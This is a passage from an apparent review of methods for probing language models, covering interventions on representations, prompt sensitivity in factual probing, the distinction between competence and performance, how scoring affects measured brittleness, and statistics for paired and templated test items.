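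To test whether the model uses an intermediate result, Merin replaces the part of the vector that encodes it with the corresponding part from another problem, and checks whether the answer changes to match. The replacement must exclude the directions that encode copied digits. In one task, the replacement changed what the model wrote in 30 percent of pairs when it included those directions, but in only 2 percent when it excluded them. Replacing random directions gives a lower baseline, and replacing the whole vector shows whether that position affects the answer at all.

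### Checks on cases with a known answer

To check that the protocol can detect a computed value, Merin also tried it where the model must have computed one. The original version of the operation swap, which compared probe accuracy instead of shares of variance, failed this check. Qwen2.5-7B wrote an intermediate result correctly 91 percent of the time, but the test, applied one token earlier, did not find that the result changed with the operation.

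This happened because accuracy had reached its ceiling. Probes could read even random functions of the two inputs with at least 0.99 accuracy, so the correct combination could not stand out. Merin switched from accuracy to shares of variance and fixed the new method before testing it on new cases. It succeeded in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, which replaced a smaller model that had made too many errors for the test to count.

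However, the revised test detects whether information is present, not whether the model uses it. In small transformers that Merin trained from scratch, the test gave a positive result wherever an intermediate value was readable, even at positions where nothing used that value.

The clearest check of the intervention involves two steps of factual recall. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". To answer, the model has to identify the country, which it never writes. Merin replaced the code for the country with the code for another country and counted how often the answer changed to the other country's capital, using 1,038 cities:

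| Position | Accuracy of reading the country | Answer changed: country code only | Answer changed: whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the city's name | 0.94–0.96 from layer 8 | 79% | 85% |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.92–1.00 from layer 12 | 0% | 0% |

The country was about equally readable at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, but only the copy at the city's name affected the answer. Someone who probed the end of the prompt would have found a copy that didn't affect the answer. This is an easy case because the signal for the country is much stronger than that for a + b in the sticker problems.

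### Cases that remain unresolved

Ouro's vectors follow the operation in the sticker problems, but this does not establish that the model first computes a + b and then subtracts c. The same pattern would appear if the model formed the answer another way and its vectors also contained a copy of c. No probe can separate the two accounts, because the answer plus c equals a + b (here, 47 + 13 = 60). Replacing the code for a + b changed the answer as predicted in about 4 percent of pairs, compared with 0.3 percent for random directions. Merin treats the question as unresolved.

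Merin also tested a claim by Kudo and colleagues (2026) that language models compute intermediate results only while writing out their reasoning. A typical problem defines b as the sum of two digits and asks for k + b. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer directly, an ordinary probe could read b at the last token of the prompt with up to 0.58 accuracy, compared with 0.20 for always guessing the most common value. This might suggest that the model had already computed b.

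To check, Merin paired problems with the same answer, such as one with k = 1 and b = 3 and another with k = 2 and b = 2, where both answers are 4. Merin then replaced the first problem's vectors at all five positions between the equation for b and the token just before the answer with those from the second. If these positions carried b to the answer, the model should combine the first problem's k with the second's b and, in this example, answer 3. The model gave the predicted answer in at most 0.3 percent of pairs, compared with 88 to 90 percent when Merin replaced the vectors at the digit that made b different.

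The model therefore did not carry b forward separately, which agrees with Kudo and colleagues. But pairs with equal answers cannot show whether it carried forward a finished answer. In pairs with different answers, the same replacement produced the other problem's answer about 8 percent of the time, which is too often to dismiss but below Merin's 10 percent threshold for a positive result. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the protocol could not show whether the model held b beforehand.

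The evidence for false negatives is stronger than the evidence about computed values, because the hidden digit appeared in four models, while the arithmetic findings come from one kind of problem in each of two models.

### Paired worlds and the path not taken

Matched inputs can also help when the information never appears in the output. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a model choosing between two paths represents what lies along the path it rejects. Gemma 4 31B read a list of rules linking states and rewards, then chose action A or B. Sion used a probe just before the answer to try to identify a state two steps along the rejected path.

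The original probe identified the right state in both members of a pair only 2.0 percent of the time, compared with 19.5 percent for a classifier that used simple features of the text and the model's choice. But the failure came at least partly from the probe, which could not even identify states that the prompt named explicitly. It represented each candidate by a fixed vector for its name. A later version used vectors taken from the prompt instead and succeeded in about 69 percent of pairs.

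That success was no more conclusive, because only two states lay two steps from the start, one on each path. A control that identified the state on the chosen path and then picked the other one succeeded in 82 percent of pairs. The probe could have succeeded the same way, without any information about the rejected path.

Sion therefore put two candidate states, here called X and Y, on the rejected path and swapped their roles between paired worlds:

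| World | X leads to | Y leads to | Model's choice | Correct answer for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reward | A dead end | A | X |
| 2 | A dead end | A reward | A | Y |

In one version, the candidates' vectors were taken from mentions of X and Y that came before the rules that differed, so the vectors were identical in both worlds. A classifier that used only these vectors and the model's choice would have to give the same answer in both worlds, and would be right exactly half the time. To do better, it would have to use the vector just before the model's answer.

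The probe's accuracy was 0.521, which was not significantly above 0.5 (p = 0.18). It did much better on two positive controls. It picked the first state on the chosen path from 12 candidates with an accuracy of 0.886, and identified the continuation of the chosen path with an accuracy of 0.756. In an earlier round with less training data, it had scored only 0.399 on the first control, and Sion had treated the result for the rejected path as inconclusive.

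When the differing rules came before those mentions of X and Y, the candidates' own vectors could differ between worlds, and accuracy on the rejected path rose to 0.703. A classifier without the vector before the answer reached at most 0.517, so the probe seems to have needed both that vector and the candidates' vectors. However, Sion ran this comparison only after seeing the main results.

Sion also had to correct the design's chance level, having first assumed that a probe without any information would get both worlds right 25 percent of the time. But a probe that always switches its answer between the worlds, in a random direction, gets both right half the time. In a simulation, such a probe wrongly passed under the original rule every time. Sion therefore scored each world separately and compared the average with 0.5.

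The result of 0.521 does not show that the model ignores the rejected path. The probe still classified one world at a time, so large differences between worlds could have hidden a small signal, as happened with the digit in the maths questions. Subtracting the average of each pair of worlds would make the test more sensitive.

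## Does the fault lie in the model, the probe or the wording?

Merin's ordinary probe missed a digit that the model had copied, so the fault lay in the probe rather than the model. Cloze prompts and direct questions raise the same problem. When a small change to the input turns a right answer into a wrong one, the model may lack the knowledge, or the cause may be the new wording, the scoring or the change itself.

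### One prompt can understate what a model knows

In 2019, Petroni and colleagues published LAMA, a collection of facts written as sentences for a model to complete, such as "Dante was born in ___". Each relation, such as place of birth, had a single handwritten prompt. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a model may have learned a fact from sentences worded differently from the prompt, so its accuracy with one prompt is only a lower bound on what it knows.

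They collected alternative prompts for 41 relations. Some came from the words that connect the two names in Wikipedia sentences, and others from translating existing prompts into German and back. They then used a separate set of facts to choose the best prompts. These are the percentages of facts that BERT completed correctly:

| Method | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer for the relation | 22.0 | 22.0 |
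| Handwritten prompt | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Best single prompt | 34.1 | 39.4 |
| Weighted combination of prompts | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| Right with at least one prompt | 52.6 | 56.1 |

Changing "plays in ___ position" to "plays at ___ position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 points. "Is a type of" scored 22.7 points higher than "is a subclass of", although it was the worst prompt Hanna and Mareček tried for categories. Both results fit their suggestion that familiar wording helps.

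The largest gain, 60 points, came from replacing "is affiliated with the ___ religion" with "who converted to ___". The new prompt is wrong for people born into their religion, so a prompt can be the most effective without expressing the relation correctly.

The last row of the table probably overstates what BERT has learned. Suppose a model has learned nothing about where anyone was born, but answers "London" to some prompts, "Paris" to others and "Rome" to the rest. It would be marked correct for everyone born in any of the three cities.

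### A tuned prompt can learn the answers

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, extended the search for better prompts with a method called OptiPrompt. It replaces the words of the prompt with vectors and adjusts them to maximize the model's correct answers on a training set, without changing the model itself. With up to 1,000 training facts per relation, none of them in the test set, the smaller BERT reached 48.6 percent accuracy.

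This may not be knowledge that earlier prompts had missed. Zhong and colleagues showed that the training facts help with the test facts, even though Dante's birthplace should reveal nothing about John Donne's. A naive Bayes classifier, trained only on the words in the subjects' names, got 24.6 percent of the test facts right without any language model. It got 59.6 percent right on membership of organisations, apparently by learning to predict FIFA for names containing "football".

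Tuned prompts can exploit such patterns too. OptiPrompt retrieved some facts even from a copy of BERT with random weights, mostly by making it produce the most common answer. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for words instead of vectors, found a prompt containing "explorers voting municipal" that made the pretrained BERT answer "bishop" regardless of the position the person had held.

To estimate how much this matters, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA in two. The easy facts are those that naive Bayes or a randomly initialised BERT could predict after training on the other facts. The hard facts are the rest. These are the smaller BERT's scores, in percent:

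| Prompts | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

OptiPrompt beats the handwritten prompts by 34 points on the easy facts but by only 9 on the hard ones. The smaller gain is the better estimate of what the handwritten prompts failed to retrieve, although the hard facts may contain patterns that the simple classifiers did not detect. BERT may also have stored many of the easy facts, since it scored higher on them even with handwritten prompts.

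*Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of factual probing, recommends using tuning methods that produce readable prompts. Readability helps, but Zhong and colleagues found that even the readable prompts from Jiang and colleagues partly reflected which answers were common in the training facts.

### How often paraphrases get the same answer

Another approach is to keep all the prompts and check whether the model answers them consistently. For *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) assembled 328 prompts for 38 relations. Annotators reviewed a sample of prompt pairs, and 95.5 percent of their judgements confirmed that the two prompts were paraphrases.

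For the politician Adriaan Pauw, the larger BERT correctly completed "was born in ___" with "Amsterdam", but it completed "is native to ___" with "Madagascar" and "is a ___-born person" with "Luxembourg".

Elazar and colleagues measure consistency over pairs of prompts. A relation with n prompts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs for each fact, and

consistency = pairs with the same answer / all pairs

If four prompts produce the correct answer, "Amsterdam", three times and "Luxembourg" once, three of the six pairs of answers agree, so consistency is 50 percent even though 75 percent of the answers are right. Consistency ignores whether answers are correct, so a method that always gives the most common answer scores 100 percent. Elazar and colleagues therefore also report paired accuracy over all the prompts for a relation.

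These are the larger BERT's results under closed-set scoring:

| Measure | Percent |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with the original LAMA prompt | 48.1 |
| Consistency | 61.1 |
| Facts right with at least one prompt | 65.7 |
| Facts right with every prompt | 29.5 |

For roughly 36 percent of the facts, the answer was right with some prompts and wrong with others. Even when two prompts had the same syntactic structure and main words, and differed only in details such as tense or word order, BERT gave different answers in about a fifth of cases.

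Training can remove some of this inconsistency. Elazar and colleagues trained the smaller BERT to give matching answers to paraphrases of three relations, then tested it on 25 others. Consistency rose from 58.2 to 64.0 percent and paired accuracy from 27.3 to 33.2, while ordinary accuracy rose by less than two points. This suggests BERT already had some facts it could not retrieve reliably. But training on the same prompts without rewarding agreement produced about half of the gain in consistency, so part of the benefit may come from familiarity with this kind of sentence.

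### Competence and performance

Chomsky distinguished competence, a person's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, what the person does with it on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates how performance can fail to reflect competence with a student who passes an exam by cheating and another who knows the material but fails from anxiety. The paper argues that research on language models almost always looks for cases like the first, where good performance is mistaken for competence, and neglects cases like the second.

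Some of a model's limitations can hide its competence. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may have received the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares this to a limit on perception rather than on thought. Comparisons with people can also be unfair. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human participants may get instructions and practice trials when models get neither.

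In research on grammar, the distinction affects which method to use. A researcher can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are". Or the researcher can quote those words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. The question tests the same knowledge of agreement, but it also tests whether the model can interpret the request and report on its own predictions.

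Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting models with measuring their probabilities directly. They tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families on four tasks, using three ways of asking. Direct probabilities nearly always gave the best results, and prompted answers matched them less closely as the task moved further from predicting the next word. A poor score on prompted questions is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a rule of grammar, which weakens the sceptical conclusions that Dentella and colleagues drew from asking models for judgements.

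The extra demands matter most for weaker models. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For grammar, they measured the cost of asking as a difference in log odds:

demand gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(b / (1 − b))

where a is accuracy from direct probabilities and b is accuracy from asking. Suppose a small model scores 0.80 and 0.55 on the two methods, and a large one scores 0.85 and 0.75. The gaps are about 1.2 and 0.6. Someone who only asked would find a 20-point difference between the models, compared with 5 points by direct probabilities.

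Hu and Frank found that the gap shrank significantly as models got larger for grammar and word prediction. It also shrank for analogies, where they compared choosing an answer with writing one. On trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, the gap tended to shrink, but not significantly. The grammar result only just reached significance (p = 0.046), and the Pythia and OLMo models scored near chance at every size when asked about grammar. All the models were untuned, so the gap may be smaller in models trained to follow instructions.

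The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models, holding that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". As Hu and Levy understand his argument, a model always computes the same probabilities from the same prompt, so it cannot recover from an error with more time, as a person might. They reply that including examples in the prompt, or having the model write out its reasoning before it answers, can correct its errors without changing its weights.

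### Knowledge that appears under one wording

The distinction between competence and performance can also be used to excuse any failure. If one right answer is enough to show knowledge and every wrong answer counts as a performance error, no result could show that a model lacks the knowledge.

A failure can be blamed on a prompt's demands only if the failed prompt demands more than the successful one. "Adriaan Pauw is native to ___" has no extra instructions, requires no special answer format and is about as long as "Adriaan Pauw was born in ___". "Is native to" may have been less common in BERT's training data, but a model with systematic knowledge should be able to handle less familiar phrases. A model that can name a birthplace only after "was born in" resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of someone who has memorized a phrase book without learning the language.

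How much evidence a researcher needs therefore depends on the claim. One right answer can show that a model has stored a fact, if the answer didn't come from guessing or a tuned prompt. To show that the model knows the fact systematically, a researcher needs right answers across a range of ordinary wordings. The test of BERT with plural prompts used only an odd wording.

Repeating the same question does not supply this evidence. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8 percent. The model may have followed the other speakers' answer while still encoding the correct one, so this drop alone does not show that its knowledge was poor.

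A comparison between facts is more informative. Xu and colleagues also asked several related questions for each fact and calculated

score = p₀ · (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_m)^(1/m)

where p₀ is the share of right answers to the main question and p₁ to p_m are the shares for the m related ones. If the model always answers the main question correctly and its shares on four related questions are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the score is about 0.71. They applied this to facts that the models always answered correctly on their own. When one other speaker was misleading, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the 35 percent of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35 percent with the lowest. The three other models showed a similar difference. Success on linked questions therefore gives some indication of how well a right answer will hold up.

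### How much of the problem is scoring?

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a difference of up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of the reported effect of wording to scoring methods. Many studies compare the probabilities of fixed answer options or search the output for an exact format, so they can mark a correct answer wrong because it is phrased differently.

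Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 templates. With conventional scoring on ARC-Challenge, a science test, Gemma 2 9B scored from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model compared each response with the correct answer, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. (The paper also reports a range of 17 points for the scores from this second method, but that would require a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points across 12 templates, so the range was probably 1.7.) On a maths benchmark, careful rules for recognising equivalent answers worked about as well as the model used as a judge.

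This is strong evidence that scoring caused the largest swings. However, the templates changed the instructions and answer format but not the questions. Individual answers also changed even though the averages were stable. Human annotators checked one model's responses to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 27 percent of the questions, the response was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48 percent. The model may have been guessing at many of these, but its answers were not robust to the template.

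Studies that reword the questions still find drops in accuracy. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) had two 7-billion-parameter models rewrite science questions for each other, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. However, some rewrites added or omitted information, and the strict answer format caused some errors.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, checked the meaning of their altered questions more carefully. They judged that 99.8 percent kept everything needed for the answer. These are average drops in accuracy, in points, over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

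| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 0.0 |

Each figure is for the most harmful change in its group, so chance variation could account for some of the smaller figures. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by standardising the language.

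They also separate differences between questions from differences between versions of a question. If pᵢ is the share of versions of question i that a model answers correctly, then

prompt variance = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

item variance = variance of pᵢ across questions

Suppose two models each score 50 percent overall. One is right on every version of half the questions and wrong on every version of the rest, so its prompt variance is 0 and its item variance is 0.25. The other is right on half the versions of every question, so its prompt variance is 0.25 and its item variance is 0. In the benchmarks, changes that kept the meaning accounted for up to half of a model's total variance. This is an upper limit on their effect, because the researchers ran each version only once and could not separate the effect of the changes from random variation in the output.

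Rewording prompts does not always matter. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which studies how models choose what to save, found no reliable shift in four models when it paraphrased 262 prompts. Overall, the evidence suggests that better scoring removes most of the very large swings between prompt formats, but not the losses from typos or the changes in individual answers.

### Tests that narrow down the cause

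Each of the following tests can exclude one explanation for a change in a probing result:

| Test | Informative result | Explanation it excludes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give people the altered questions | They still answer correctly | The change garbled the text or altered the answer | The fault lies in the model, the probe or the prompt |
| Train a new probe on the altered inputs | It succeeds | The change removed the information | The new probe relies on a different cue |
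| Vary the prompt | The model succeeds with other ordinary wordings | The model lacks the fact | It guessed, or a tuned prompt supplied the answer |
| Train a classifier on surface features only | It does no better than chance | Those features explain the original success | The probe used a cue that the classifier did not receive |
| Intervene on the representation | The output changes as predicted | The model does not use the information | The intervention also changed something else |

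Testing people should come first, because a model's errors are weak evidence of a fault in the model if careful readers make them too. Asking annotators whether a text kept its meaning, as Romanou and colleagues did, is an easier substitute, but it doesn't show how often people would answer the altered question correctly.

The opposite results are harder to interpret. When a new probe fails, the information may be missing or too weak for the probe to detect. This applies to the probes that Haller and colleagues retrained on altered text, which increasingly failed. When a surface classifier succeeds, the original probe may still have used something deeper than the surface cue. To find out, the researcher needs training data in which the cue no longer predicts the label. When an intervention fails, it may have targeted a copy of the information that the model doesn't use, like the country code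 at the end of Merin's prompts.

No single test can show that the model is at fault. Evidence for that conclusion accumulates when people answer the altered questions correctly, the model fails with many ordinary wordings, and sensitive probes trained on similar inputs do not detect the relevant information. The tests also address different claims, so an intervention cannot make up for a badly worded question, and a better prompt cannot show which part of a representation the model uses.

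### Comparing matched items

Before looking for a cause, a researcher needs to know that the change in the result is real. Two versions of the same item are not independent, so the analysis should keep them together. McNemar's test, which Elazar and colleagues used to check their training gains, considers only the items whose result changed:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

where b is the number of items that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right. Without a real effect, z falls between about −2 and 2 in 95 percent of experiments.

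In Navarro Carranza's study, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 90 to 84 percent on 300 easy questions, a net loss of 18 correct answers. For that drop, z would be 4.2 if the model lost 18 correct answers and gained none, but 2.0 if it lost 48 and gained 30. Navarro Carranza reports that losses were more common than gains but does not give the counts, which readers would need to judge the result.

### A thousand sentences from ten templates

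McNemar's test assumes that the items are independent of one another, which is often false in probing research. Suppose a researcher writes ten templates and fills each with 100 different sets of words. A model's accuracy on the ten templates, in percent, is

98, 96, 94, 92, 90, 84, 78, 70, 56 and 42

The average is 80. Treating the 1,000 sentences as independent gives a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.013

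and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 77.5 to 82.5 percent.

But sentences from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. If the researcher wants to draw conclusions about the construction in general, the ten templates are the sample. Their accuracies have a standard deviation of 18.7 points, so the standard error is

18.7 / √10 = 5.9 points

With only ten templates, the interval extends 2.26 standard errors on either side, from about 67 to 93 percent. To get a standard error this large from independent sentences, the researcher would need only about 46 of them:

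0.8 × 0.2 / 0.059² ≈ 46

Using 1,000 sentences per template instead of 100 would shrink the margin of error only from about 13.4 to 13.2 points. Spreading the original 1,000 sentences over 100 templates that vary as much as these ten would reduce it to about 4.3 points. The narrow interval is valid only for a claim about these ten templates.

Comparisons between two versions have the same problem. Suppose a small change lowers accuracy on the last template from 42 to 2 percent and changes no answers on the other nine. Overall accuracy falls by four points. With 40 losses and no gains, McNemar's test gives a z of 6.3, which looks conclusive. But when the change is calculated for each template, the average is −4 points with a standard error of 4. This result is no evidence of a general effect, though it is a good reason to examine the last template.

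For more complicated designs, researchers can use a bootstrap. They draw templates at random with replacement, keep all of each template's sentences and versions, and recalculate the result. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. With as few as ten templates, this interval is somewhat too narrow, but drawing individual sentences would be far worse. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* also groups related prompts when it calculates its intervals.

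Trained probes add another source of variation, because a different training sample would produce a different probe. In simulations with no real effect, Braun found that resampling the test items while keeping the probe fixed gave false positives up to 9 percent of the time. A test that refitted the probe each time had a false positive rate of 2 percent. The p-value of Braun's only significant result on real models rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once the calculation included the uncertainty in a correction for surface differences.

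### What to report

*The Wording Effect* (2026) proposes reporting the worst and best accuracy over all rewordings that keep the meaning, alongside the usual score. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) compared 132,000 prompt variations and found that prompts with higher average scores also had more stable scores, although a score near 100 percent has little room to vary.

Paired accuracy depends on the number of versions of each item. If a model has an independent 95 percent chance of answering each version correctly, its paired accuracy is about 90 percent with two versions and 60 percent with ten. Researchers should therefore report the number of versions and the average accuracy alongside paired accuracy.
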